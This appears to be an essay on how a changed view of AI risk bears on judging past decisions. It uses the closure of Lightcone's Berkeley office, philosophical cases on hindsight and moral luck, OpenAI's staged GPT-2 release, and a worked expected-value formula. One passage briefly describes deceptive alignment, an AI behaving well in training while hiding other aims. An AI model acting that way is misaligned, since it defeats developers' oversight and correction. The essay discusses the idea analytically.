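# Judging past organisational decisions after a change of view about AI risk

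## An office closure and the argument it started

People who work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence often change their minds about how large those dangers are, how soon they will arrive or how hard they will be to avert. They then tend to reassess their organisations' past decisions, such as the grants they made, the research programmes they ran, the companies they helped to found and the models they released. Someone who has become more worried may regret a grant to an AI company, while someone who has become less worried may decide that the same grant did a lot of good. These judgements matter because funders and staff use them to decide whom to trust and what to do next. People in the field have argued publicly about whether a change of view about AI risk justifies a new judgement of past decisions.

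Their arguments use a few recurring terms. AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, which many of them call "doom". The worst case people usually have in mind is human extinction. Alignment is making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, as opposed to how safely they do it. Timelines are estimates of when AI that can transform the world will arrive. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, and updating is changing a credence in response to evidence. For example, a researcher updates if a surprising result lowers their credence in doom from 50% to 30%.

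Many of the people involved belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Others come from the rationalist community, an overlapping group centred on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI.

### The office in Berkeley

One of the arguments followed the closure of an office in Berkeley, California. Lightcone Infrastructure, the parent organisation of LessWrong, opened it in August 2021 for people working on AI risk and related causes. According to LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* page, the organisation exists to provide tools, spaces and other support to people who are trying to make humanity's long-term future go well. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone, and his colleague Ben Pace chose many of the people admitted to the office. In January 2023 they posted messages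 on the office's internal chat explaining to its users why they meant to close it. The last day was March 24. That month they published the messages, with some figures, as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023).

The office cost $70,000 a month in rent, around $35,000 in food and drink and about $5,000 in contractors' time. Lightcone's own staff time added a guessed $75,000 a year, for a total of about $116,000 a month, or $1.4 million a year. (One reader mistook the staff figure for a monthly one and calculated a total of $185,000 a month.) Between 500 and 600 people used the office at some point, counting guests and partygoers, and a hundred or more had roughly permanent access. Three organisations, FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured, had their main office there. Participants in SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, used it for two and a half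 months.

Habryka and Pace say the rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be. Lightcone started in a WeWork because it wanted to find out quickly whether anybody wanted an office at all, and it had the place running in three weeks. For about a year after that, it wanted to be able to leave at two months' notice. The extra expense is easy to judge in retrospect because the alternative was an ordinary lease, whose price is easy to find out. Nobody in the discussion disputed the point.

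Money had little to do with the closure, though. In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Pace wrote that he expected Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, would have kept paying at that price. The two men worried about whether the office had been good for the world.

### Why its founders feared harm

Habryka had seen the office as a multiplier, whose value depended on whether the surrounding community of effective altruists, rationalists and alignment researchers was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. If it was, helping it grow and fixing its faults was one of the best things anyone could do. He had doubted the premise for some time, and during 2022 he lost much of his remaining trust. The collapse that November of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors,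 contributed strongly. Habryka said he thought such work was likely enough to be harmful that he could no longer justify the effort and money Lightcone was putting into it, though he did not say he knew the office had done harm.

FTX was the clearest example of harm on his list, and he thought it less of an outlier than others did, because he saw the same loose relationship to honesty in much of the community. His larger worry was AI. He thought talk of AI risk had made people eager to build very powerful systems when it should have made them wary. He also believed that people worried about the risk had done much to bring such systems closer, by helping to found the leading AI companies and by developing the human-feedback training that made models commercially attractive (others dispute both charges). Since he held that humanity's chances of survival improve with more time, he counted anything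 that shortened timelines as damage. Estimates in the comments varied so widely that the shortening seems to have been hard to measure. One reader put it at less than four years and another at around five, while a third had assumed people meant ten to forty.

Some of the harm Habryka feared came directly from the office. He suspected that by founding it he had entrenched a social hierarchy with little connection to anything he valued, and he regretted giving in to pressure to keep out interesting but socially awkward people. He was also suspicious of his own reasoning. He wrote that part of it might be the ordinary alienation of someone whose social circle has become more professional, and that people in that state are good at inventing fancy reasons for preferring the old days.

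Pace's first complaints were practical. Running two sites took up his time, an office was hard to experiment with, and he saw few new projects come out of it except between people who already had a long history together. His other complaints were about the community. For the past year he had decided whom to let in mostly by their standing among effective altruists, and he had come to think that this admitted more and more people who were there for the salaries and connections. The projects that stood to gain most from Lightcone's resources, including FTX, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not seem to him to be built on the principles he cared about.

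Several readers could not see how an office shared the blame for all this. One of the two authors replied that a huge part of what the office did was to cause people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic, which he regarded as central players in an AI arms race. Pace compared the office to a well-run branch of a large company. He said an employee may like everything the branch does, but if the chief executive is stealing or the product is unethical, the branch still contributes to the company's output, and the employee should act accordingly. He also described how a clever and charismatic person with terrible ethics could get into the office on the strength of a good reputation, recruit capable people who expect to do good, and put them to work on something corrupt. Pace expected that Bankman-Fried would have been welcome in the office if it had existed when he was starting out.

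The two founders had somewhat different reasons for closing the office. Pace wanted to move on mainly because he thought Lightcone could do something greater with its time, and he considered the office worth supporting for most of its life, including the last six months. Habryka, as Pace understood him, wanted to step back from the whole community and ask whether Lightcone's resources were improving the world at all. Someone can close a project for Pace's reason and still believe it did good, so the closure alone is poor evidence that even the founders had reached a settled verdict on the office.

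There was also evidence in the office's favour. Before the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other people, for about 45 minutes each, and learned of positive effects he had not known about. One former SERI MATS participant wrote that, by their own subjective estimate, the office had more than tripled the rate at which they learned alignment research. The most detailed critic in the thread pointed out that Habryka and Pace had listed only possible harms, and argued that this method was likely to give the wrong answer about nearly anything. The critic also noted that a harmful community can contain helpful projects, and that people at the office had seemed, if anything, strongly opposed to shortening timelines.

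Judging the decision to open the office requires some idea of what would have happened if Lightcone had never opened it. The thread contains little evidence about this. One commenter understood that the resident organisations had raised money for a new office within a few weeks, partly from the funders who supported Lightcone, and expected their work to carry on much as before. If so, they might also have found office space in 2021, although by 2023 they had the advantage of already being a group. Another commenter assumed that a typical resident would have done the same work elsewhere at two-thirds of the productivity. On that assumption, with 30 full-time people, the office added ten person-months of work each month. The assumption is a guess, and it covers only the amount of work done, so the estimate does not account for harm from any extra work that made AI more dangerous.

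### Noosphere89's inference

A commenter writing as Noosphere89 thought that Habryka and Pace had the sign of their impact on AI wrong, and argued that it had been positive and massive. The argument started from a change in Noosphere89's own credence in AI doom rather than from the office. That credence had fallen from 80% to somewhere between 1% and 10%, which Noosphere89 said implied that the two men had done far more good than they supposed.

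Noosphere89 gave four main reasons for the new optimism. First, deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training while hiding other aims, now seemed unlikely, because a model would learn its developers' intended goal before it understood the world well enough to scheme. Second, Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it, seemed a milder problem than feared. The researcher John Wentworth had used air conditioners to show the law at work in consumer markets, but Noosphere89 thought other commenters had refuted the example. Third, empirical findings about AI systems seemed to generalise surprisingly far, which made experimental work at companies such as OpenAI more valuable for safety. Fourth, Noosphere89 believed that things in general turn out less bad than people fear.

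Each of these four reasons is open to challenge. One reader doubted the first because developers usually train a model on a large amount of general text before teaching it what they want, so it learns about the world before it learns the goal. Noosphere89 replied that a newer method builds in human preferences from the start, and put the chance that developers would adopt it or a successor at 50–70%. Even if all four reasons are sound, they concern how AI systems learn and how the world tends to go, not what happened in the Berkeley office.

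That gap drew a short reply: "You're using a time difference as evidence for the sign of one causal arrow?" The time difference is between Noosphere89's old and new estimates. The causal arrow runs from Lightcone's activities to the level of AI risk, and its sign is whether those activities lowered or raised the risk. Comparing a person's beliefs in two different years is not the same as comparing the world with the office to the world without it. If Noosphere89's credence in doom is now 5%, that figure is equally compatible with Lightcone having lowered the risk from 5.1% and with it having raised the risk from 4.9%.

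Noosphere89 did not understand the objection and restated the case. The old pessimism had rested largely on the belief that researchers could not solve alignment by trial and error, and that belief now looked badly mistaken. If step-by-step empirical work has a good chance of solving the problem, past spending on it did more good than it had seemed to do.

This argument is better than the first version because it rests on the value of a kind of research, rather than inferring more credit directly from less doom. But it still doesn't address Lightcone. The next commenter asked why alignment turning out to be easy would be evidence that Lightcone had a positive impact. The commenter conceded that anyone who held the crude theory that Lightcone was bad because alignment is hard would have to give it up on learning that alignment is easy, but didn't think Habryka and Pace held that theory.

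Another commenter supplied the missing explanation. They took Noosphere89 to believe that Lightcone had helped to bring in and train researchers who do practical, experimental alignment work. This work makes AI systems safer, but some of it also advances capabilities. If alignment is relatively easy, the safety benefit is large and outweighs the harm. If alignment is very hard, the research does little to make systems safer, but the systems it helped to improve are just as capable and dangerous. The office was therefore good in the first case and bad in the second, so someone who used to think alignment was hard and now thinks it is easy has a reason to revise their judgement of it.

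On this model, the inference works only if Lightcone added researchers whom the field would otherwise have lacked, or made them noticeably better, which no estimate of doom can show. The point at which benefits outweigh harms must also fall in the right place. In the last reply in the exchange, Noosphere89 did not address the suggested reading and traced the disagreement to an assumption attributed to Habryka and Pace, that alignment can't be solved by trial and error and generally reduces capabilities. The second part of that assumption could be true even if the first is false. Several of the harms on the founders' list also have no connection with the difficulty of alignment. Whether alignment is easy or hard, the fraud at FTX lost its customers the same money, and an office that shuts out awkward people still shuts them out.

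Noosphere89 and Habryka had also changed their minds about different things. Habryka's change concerned how the office worked, because he had come to distrust the people through whom it was supposed to do good. Noosphere89 had revised a belief about the technology, and the office's existence could not have made that technology easier or harder to align. Noosphere89 still agreed with Habryka that Lightcone was right to close the office, and objected only to a major part of the reasoning.

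The exchange doesn't settle what a changed view of AI risk implies about an old decision, or what else a person must believe for it to imply anything. It also leaves open what such a change does not imply, even when it is as large as Noosphere89's fall of at least 70 percentage points.

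## What it can mean to call a past decision good

Noosphere89 believed that the Berkeley office had done far more good than Habryka and Pace supposed. That is a belief about what the office led to. Whether Lightcone acted sensibly in opening it, given what its staff knew in August 2021, is a separate question, and a person can answer yes to either one and no to the other. Someone who calls a past decision good may be making any of four claims:

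- The decision was reasonable on the evidence its makers had.
- The decision was reasonable on the evidence its makers should have gathered.
- The decision had good effects.
- The decision's expected effect is good, given what people know now.

The claims about the makers' evidence are *ex ante* judgements, based on the information available at the time of the decision, while the claims about effects are *ex post* judgements, based on everything people know today. An effect here is the difference between what followed from a decision and what would have happened had it gone the other way (the counterfactual).

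Having good effects and having a good expected effect are easy to confuse. A decision's expected effect is the average of its possible effects, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a funder paid for safety research that, based on everything people now know, has a 10% chance of having prevented a disaster and a 90% chance of having wasted the money. If the disaster would have been bad enough, the grant's expected effect is very good, even though it probably achieved nothing. Nobody knows yet whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, so people who say that a past decision made one more or less likely can usually defend only a claim about its expected effect.

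### The doctor and the miners

Philosophers have a standard example of a choice that seems right even though the person making it knows that another option would turn out better. It comes from a 1991 article by Frank Jackson, which Mason (2013) quotes and discusses in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. A doctor, Jill, has to treat a patient, John, for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and Jill has no way to tell which.

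Almost everyone who has written about the case agrees with Jackson that Jill should prescribe drug A, even though she knows it is not the best of the three. If, for illustration, a complete cure scores 10, partial relief 8 and John's death −1,000, then drug A is worth about 8. Drugs B and C each offer an even chance of 10 or −1,000, which averages −495. Jill would have to be more than 99.8% sure that B was the cure for it to be the better choice.

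Suppose B was the cure, and researchers later discover that a patient's blood type determines which drug cures and which kills. Mason points out that Jill can then naturally say that the right thing would have been to prescribe B. John can just as naturally say that Jill did the right thing and that prescribing B would have been wrong. They don't contradict each other, because Jill wants to learn something for her next patient and John is judging his doctor. Had Jill tossed a coin and given John B, the effects would have been perfect but the decision would still have been reckless. Suppose instead that journals had already published the link with blood type and Jill had a cheap test in her cupboard. Prescribing A would still have been reasonable on the evidence she had, but not on the evidence she should have gathered.

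The miners case has the same structure. *The Case of the Miners* (Andrić 2013) traces it to a 1988 work by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who credited an earlier book by Donald Regan. In the version discussed in *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010), ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Floodwater is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft, which would send all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and only the lowest miner drowns.

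| Action | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | All saved | All drown |
| Block shaft B | All drown | All saved |
| Block neither shaft | One drowns | One drowns |

If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, five die on average if the rescuers block one shaft, and one dies if they block neither. The rescuers should block neither, although they know that some other action would be better. Blocking shaft A is the better choice only when they are more than 90% sure that the miners are in it.

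A rule of doing whatever is most likely to be best would therefore be wrong for the rescuers, because it rules out blocking neither shaft, which has no chance of being best. Kolodny and MacFarlane give an everyday parallel. A driver shouldn't speed through a blind junction on a country road merely because there is very probably no car coming. If the hazard were a mud puddle, speeding through might be fine at the same odds.

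The case can also mislead anyone who judges the rescuers afterwards. It seems true that if the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block shaft A, and that if the miners are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to block shaft B. Since the miners are in one shaft or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, which is wrong. Many philosophers avoid this conclusion by distinguishing an objective sense of "ought", which depends on all the facts, from a subjective sense, which depends only on what the agent knows. Kolodny and MacFarlane instead argue that a reasoner can't always infer "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P". On either account, finding out where the miners were doesn't show that the rescuers reasoned badly.

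One of their objections to having just two senses bears directly on hindsight. They imagine an adviser who, like the rescuers, doesn't know where the miners are, but who understands better how the water will behave. If the rescuers leave both shafts open, the first rush of water will bring down a clay wall that seals off shaft A, and shaft B will flood completely. If they block shaft A, the sandbags will eventually give way, the water will divide and one miner will drown. The adviser tells them to block shaft A, which is the best action given what the adviser knows, but not given all the facts or the rescuers' own evidence.

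People who look back on decisions about AI are usually in the adviser's position, since they know more than the decision-makers did but still don't know everything. Suppose the rescuers never meet the adviser and block neither shaft. The miners turn out to be in shaft A, and all ten live. The decision was reasonable given the rescuers' evidence and had the best possible effects. But given what the adviser knew, it was a bad bet, because it would lead to five deaths on average, compared with one for blocking shaft A.

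### Parfit's senses of right and wrong

Parfit named some of these distinctions in *On What Matters* (2011). *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong if the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong if the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true. A man who throws a baby's sweet into the dirt for his own amusement, unaware that it contains poison, acts wrongly in the belief-relative sense even though he saves the baby's life. Rightness can be defined in the same three ways.

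The claim that a decision had good effects is close to fact-relative rightness but weaker, because a decision can improve on its counterfactual without being the best option available. Both ex ante claims fall under evidence-relative rightness. They differ because "available evidence" can mean either the evidence the agent already had or the evidence anyone could have found by looking. The magazine article separates these questions and adds the hydrologist's question of whether an act would be wrong given what *we* know, even if the agent doesn't know it. This last question matches none of Parfit's three senses.

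Belief-relative rightness matches none of the four claims. A team that acted sensibly on a sincere but baseless belief was right only in this sense, which means only that it meant well. Mason prefers to ask what a reasonable person would have believed in the circumstances, because a person's actual beliefs might be crazy.

Parfit's definitions also need changing to fit the miners case. Kiesewetter (2012), in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, observes that the rescuers' beliefs are all true. So under a test of what would be right, given all the facts, if their beliefs were true, they should pick the correct shaft and save everyone, but Parfit held that they ought to take the safe option. One remedy is to define the right action as the one that is best on the probabilities the evidence supports. "Reasonable" has that meaning in the ex ante claims.

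Some philosophers deny that the ex ante claims are about rightness. Fred Feldman, discussing a case like Jill's, insisted that the right act is the one that would actually turn out best. Peter Graham argues that people who receive new information think they are learning what their obligations were all along. Mason answers that a colleague who tells Jill to prescribe B is in effect reporting on the colleague's own evidence, and that Jill would respond by asking what that evidence is. The dispute matters less for a past decision. Feldman can agree that Jill was reasonable and Mason can agree that B would have worked better, so their remaining disagreement is about which of these facts the word "right" should describe.

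### What later evidence can change

Later events can't change the evidence that decision-makers had, but an observer can learn more about what that evidence was or what it supported. For example, a memo may surface showing that a manager knew about a danger, or someone may notice a mistake in the original reasoning that a careful reader could have caught at the time. Learning that alignment is easy would be different, because that information wasn't available to anyone in Berkeley in 2021.

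To judge what information the decision-makers should have gathered, we need to know how much time and money the search would have taken and what reason they had to look. Showing that an inquiry would have uncovered something important isn't enough, because almost any decision would have gone better after exactly the right inquiry. Nobody can fault Jill, for example, for omitting a blood test that no one yet knew was relevant.

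A decision's actual effects do not depend on what people later find out. New evidence changes only people's estimates of those effects, and relevant evidence includes the results, similar cases elsewhere and what rival organisations were about to do. A decision's expected effect depends on what is known, so it can change from good to bad and back again as knowledge grows, without anyone having made a mistake. Anyone who states an expected effect should be ready to give the date of the knowledge it is based on.

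These distinctions are not entirely sharp in practice, because a result is sometimes evidence of the quality of the thinking behind it. But people tend to give that evidence too much weight (outcome bias) and to overestimate how predictable the result was (hindsight bias).

### Gauguin's gamble

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that some choices are neither justified nor unjustified when they are made. In "Moral Luck" (1976) he imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to live in Tahiti, where he hopes to become a great artist. When he leaves, he can't know whether he has the talent. Williams argued that success would justify the painter's choice, and that nothing else could.

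Williams counted only some kinds of failure against the painter. If an injury on the voyage had stopped him from ever painting again, the project would have failed, but that wouldn't have shown he was wrong to try. He would have been wrong if he had reached Tahiti, painted for years and turned out to have no gift. Williams called luck with the voyage extrinsic to the project and luck with the talent intrinsic to it. A funder could similarly distinguish a research grant that failed because the lead researcher fell ill from one that failed because the idea was never any good.

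Williams also said that even if the painter becomes a great artist, he may have no justification that his wife and children ought to accept. The argument is therefore little help to an organisation that gambled with other people's safety. Success might settle how its founders regard their decision, but the people they put at risk could still have a fair complaint.

One reply is that the painter did have evidence. He could have looked at his earlier canvases, asked other artists for their opinions and considered how often people in his position succeed, then weighed his chances against the harm to his family. If the risk was not worth taking on that evidence, his success does not make the decision good. Defenders of Williams can answer that the evidence for a project of this kind is too thin to support an estimate, and that the successful painter looks back from a life the choice created,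 so he can hardly wish it undone. The point about thin evidence seems weaker for organisations than for artists, since organisations can usually consult some record of similar ventures, though the founders of a new kind of company may have very little.

Thomas Nagel replied to Williams in the same year, objecting that if success can't justify the painter to other people, his feelings about it need not be moral feelings. Nagel saw the problem as a conflict between the principle that nobody is to blame for what they can't control and the way people assign blame in practice. Suppose two drunk drivers each swerve onto the pavement, and only one hits and kills a pedestrian. People blame that driver far more, even though the only difference was whether someone was walking there.

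In *Dilemmas, Luck, and the Two Faces of Morality*, Johann Frick uses "moral outcome luck" for the idea that how blameworthy someone is can depend on results of their action that were at least partly beyond their control. Nagel also listed luck in people's characters, in the causes that shaped them and in the situations they face. A German who emigrated to Argentina on business in 1930 may have led a harmless life there even though he would have run a concentration camp had he stayed in Germany. Similarly, an AI company may have a clean record because it never had the money to build anything dangerous. Nagel found that when he subtracted everything outside a person's control, almost nothing remained to judge, and he didn't think the problem had a solution.

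Philosophers who reject moral luck have to explain why it seems so natural to blame the two drivers differently. Some say that onlookers can't see how carelessly each person drove, so they infer it from the damage. On this view, onlookers who knew that both had been equally careless would have no reason to blame them differently. Michael Zimmerman distinguishes how much someone is to blame from how many things they are to blame for. He holds that the driver who hit the pedestrian is to blame for a death and the other driver isn't, but that they are equally blameworthy. Susan Wolf agrees that the drivers are equally at fault, but she expects the one who killed to feel worse about it and would think less of a driver who attributed the death to bad luck and moved on. Other philosophers accept that outcomes affect blame, much as the law does when it punishes murder more severely than attempted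 murder.

Zimmerman's distinction fits the four claims best. The effects of a decision determine what its makers are responsible for, while the evidence they had, or should have had, determines how much blame they deserve. Someone who believes in moral luck would say that the effects also help determine blame. Because the dispute is about blame, both sides can agree that a harmful decision was reasonable on the evidence.

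### Being glad it happened

Founders and staff often judge an old decision by whether they are glad it was made. Elizabeth Harman (2009) shows in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* that this can mislead them even when their gladness is reasonable.

Harman argues that expecting to be glad of a decision doesn't always mean one should make it. The inference looks sound when she reasons that she should work on her paper tonight and skip the cinema, because she will be glad tomorrow that she did. But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can also expect to love the child and be glad she had it. Her gladness will be reasonable, even if she admits that things would have gone better had she waited. It doesn't follow that she should have a baby now, because she can also predict that if she waits, she will love the child she has later and be glad of that decision instead.

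Harman's explanation is that what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom they love, which can change while their information stays the same. A preference that is reasonable afterwards may therefore have been unreasonable beforehand. Stronger gladness also isn't better evidence that a choice is right. In another of her examples, a woman with four children is only just managing. If she had a fifth, she would be gladder of it than she would ever be of having stopped at four, because love stirs more feeling than prudence, but she still shouldn't have a fifth.

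Harman counts later gladness about a choice as evidence that it was the better one, because that is usually why people are glad of it. Other facts can cancel this evidence. Gladness stops being evidence if it is unreasonable, rests on misleading information, or comes from love for someone or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

Harman's examples are personal, but people form attachments through organisations too. Those who found their closest colleagues at the Berkeley office may reasonably be glad that it existed, whether or not opening it was wise. Noosphere89's favourable view came instead from arguments about how AI systems learn. When new information changes how someone feels about a decision, the feeling adds nothing to that information, so it is better to examine the information directly.

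### The caution over GPT-2

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is a good test of the four claims because people who worked there at the time have since given different accounts of it. The language model could write poetry and several coherent paragraphs of prose (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*), but longer passages often degenerated into gibberish. OpenAI cited the danger of misuse and at first withheld the full model, which had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November.

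OpenAI used the time between stages to collect evidence. In August it reported that in one group of readers, 72% had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. People had picked some of the GPT-2 samples by hand to imitate a disinformation campaign. Automatic detectors identified synthetic text with an accuracy in the low to mid 90s in percentage terms, but OpenAI thought a working system might need 99.9% or more. Four outside institutions were studying the model, and OpenAI wrote that their findings, or misuse of the August version, could still change its plan to release the full model. By November it had learned that the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the August version 6.72, and this small difference made it more inclined to go ahead. Researchers had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI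 had found no strong evidence of misuse so far, but it acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

Critics in 2019 thought OpenAI's caution was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model, arguing that its importance outweighed the risks. Except when they questioned OpenAI's motives, these critics were judging the decision ex ante, before anyone knew how it would turn out. They may have been right, but the case for their view has to rest on what people knew in 2019, not on the model's later harmlessness.

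OpenAI returned to the subject in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental task as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden leap, but now expected a series of steadily more useful systems. On the old view, all a developer could do was practise for the leap by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI wrote was its approach with GPT-2. On the new view, a developer makes the next system safe by releasing the current one and learning from it.

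OpenAI described its 2019 decision as one that made sense given a belief it held then, which is Parfit's belief-relative sense, and implied that such caution has a lower expected value on its present view. Read strictly, OpenAI didn't claim that it had been unreasonable. Nolan took it to mean also that the fears had proved overblown and some of the old critics had been right. The word "outsized" could mean that the caution was too great for what GPT-2 turned out to be capable of, or too great for what anyone could tell in February 2019, and only the second would be a criticism of the people who decided.

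Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, was closely involved in the discussions about the release. On X, he rejected the company's account of its own history. He wrote that none of the caution had rested on the idea that AGI would arrive suddenly, and that releasing the model in steps while sharing the lessons was just what OpenAI now called iterative deployment. He granted that releasing the whole model at once would probably have turned out fine, but denied that this would have made it responsible given the information at the time. He could consistently concede this point about effects and still defend the decision on the evidence its makers had, as in the example of John and his doctor.

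OpenAI's own posts from August and November 2019 mostly support Brundage's account of the history. They cite misuse and describe research that fed into each later release, and they don't mention a sudden leap. One detail fits the company's 2025 account better. By November, other developers had released larger language models, which left less reason to hold GPT-2 back, but OpenAI kept to its staged plan to provide a test case for developers of future, more powerful systems. This was a kind of practice, though someone can value practice without expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

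It is harder to judge whether the caution was proportionate to the evidence available in 2019. Nobody can recall a model after publishing it, and waiting delayed researchers by some months, so even a modest chance of serious misuse could justify going slowly. But by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding its own copy could prevent less harm. The company's decision is easier to defend on the question of what evidence it should have gathered, because releasing the model in stages was a way of gathering it.

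Even if GPT-2 was harmless, that doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI decided badly by releasing it in stages. Someone might argue that if GPT-2 was harmless, OpenAI ought to have released it at once, and that since it was harmless, OpenAI ought to have done so. This argument has the same form as the one about the miners, and its conclusion may be true in light of all the facts. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made much the same point about the worries of 2019, writing, "The concerns look silly now, but that's hindsight." He thought the release turned out to have no harmful impact, but OpenAI went in stages to test that while it could still stop.

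Even the ex post claims are less settled than they look. The apparent lack of serious misuse after the full release in November 2019 is some reason to think that a full release in February would have been harmless too, but by November the public had had nine months' warning and some detection tools. OpenAI's caution also had effects that didn't depend on how dangerous GPT-2 was. OpenAI reported that teams at Hugging Face, a language software company, and at the Allen Institute for AI with the University of Washington had explicitly adopted similar staged releases. Whether that was good depends on how useful staged release proves with more capable models.

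Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when it trained GPT-2 and later moved to Anthropic. In a 2024 retrospective, which Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*, he held that risks forecast from a good understanding of the technology eventually arrive. But he thought forecasters had a poor record of predicting when they would arrive, at what scale and how severe the effects would be. He considered this a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy, and he urged great caution about giving governments powers that they would be reluctant to hand back. He still supported the original GPT-2 paper's recommendation that governments monitor AI's capabilities and effects on society.

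Clark's observation is about how far to trust a method of prediction. It is relevant to what a reasonable forecaster should believe today, and so to the next decision about whether to hold a model back. It would count against the February 2019 decision only to the extent that OpenAI's staff could have consulted the method's poor record at the time, and GPT-2 was itself one of the early cases in that record.

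## How a new view of AI risk changes the estimated effect of an old decision

Someone who changes their mind about AI risk may also need to change their estimate of what an old decision did. A short formula determines whether they do, and by how much. It starts from a list of possible states of the world, such as alignment being hard or alignment being easy. A state has to be a fact that the decision could not have changed. For each state *s*, P(s) is the person's credence that *s* is the actual state, and D(s) is the change the decision makes to the probability of catastrophe in that state. Then:

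Expected effect = the sum, over all states, of P(s) × D(s)

A positive result means that the decision raised the risk on average, and a negative result means that it lowered it.

D(s) already includes the comparison with the counterfactual, but total risk, the overall probability of an AI catastrophe, averages only the chances of catastrophe given what people actually did.

New credences can change the expected effect only if D(s) differs between states. Credences add up to 100%, so a new view only moves probability between states, which makes no difference if the decision adds the same amount of risk in each one. With just two states, the change in the expected effect equals the change in one state's credence multiplied by the difference between D(s) in that state and D(s) in the other.

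### A research centre

Suppose that a funder once paid to set up a research centre, and that alignment is either hard or easy. *Success without dignity*, an essay on how humanity might avoid an AI catastrophe, treats it as plausible that the alignment problem is easy or even non-existent for roughly human-level systems, and also plausible that it is "fiendishly hard".

The centre's researchers make AI systems somewhat safer and somewhat more capable. As in the favourable reading of Noosphere89's argument, their work does net harm if alignment is hard and net good if alignment is easy. The figures below are invented.

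| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe with the centre | 95% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe without it | 94.9% | 5.3% |
| Effect of the centre, in percentage points | +0.1 | −0.3 |

At first the funder is a pessimist, with 80% credence that alignment is hard. Total risk is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5% = 77%. The centre's expected effect on risk is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = +0.02 points, so the grant looks slightly harmful.

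The funder later becomes an optimist and lowers its credence in hard alignment to 10%, which reduces its estimate of total risk to 14%. The centre's expected effect on risk is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.3) = −0.26 percentage points, so the grant looks helpful. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, a reduction of 0.26 percentage points prevents about 21 million deaths on average.

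The centre's expected effect changes from positive to negative when the credence in hard alignment rises above 75%. For any project that does good in one state and harm in the other, the threshold for the probability of the harmful state is the benefit divided by the sum of the benefit and the harm, here 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1). The benefit if alignment is easy is three times the harm if it is hard, so the centre is harmful on average only if hard alignment is more than three times as likely as easy alignment.

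A large change of view may therefore leave the sign of the estimated effect unchanged, while a small one reverses it. A funder whose credence in hard alignment falls from 70% to 10% lowers their estimate of total risk by 54 points. They thought the centre was helpful all along, but now think it did 13 times as much good. A funder whose credence falls from 76% to 74% lowers their estimate of total risk by less than two points, but switches from calling the centre harmful to calling it helpful. This reversal matters little, because the expected effect is within 0.004 points of zero both before and after.

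The threshold is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. If the harm in the hard state were 0.01 points instead of 0.1, the threshold would rise to about 97%, and the pessimist should have approved of the centre from the start. If the harm stayed at 0.1 and the benefit in the easy state were only 0.01, the threshold would fall to about 9%, and even the optimist should regard the centre as very slightly harmful.

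### Optimism that leaves the verdict alone or weakens it

Now suppose the centre adds 0.1 points of risk whether alignment is hard or easy. This could happen if its only lasting effect was to help a reckless developer who is equally dangerous either way. When the funder's credence in hard alignment falls from 80% to 10%, total risk falls from 77% to 14%, as before, but the centre's expected effect stays at +0.1 points. The funder therefore has no reason to feel better about the grant, even though the fall in total risk is a good reason to feel relieved about the future.

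Optimism can make a good project look less valuable. For example, a project might remove a hundredth of the risk that would otherwise have existed, where that risk is 95% if alignment is hard and 5% if it is easy. The project then removes 0.95 percentage points of risk if alignment is hard and 0.05 if it is easy. A pessimist with 80% credence in hard alignment expects it to have removed 0.77 points, and an optimist with 10% credence expects 0.14. Both think the project did good, but the optimist's estimate of the benefit is less than a fifth of the pessimist's because the optimist thinks there was less risk to remove.

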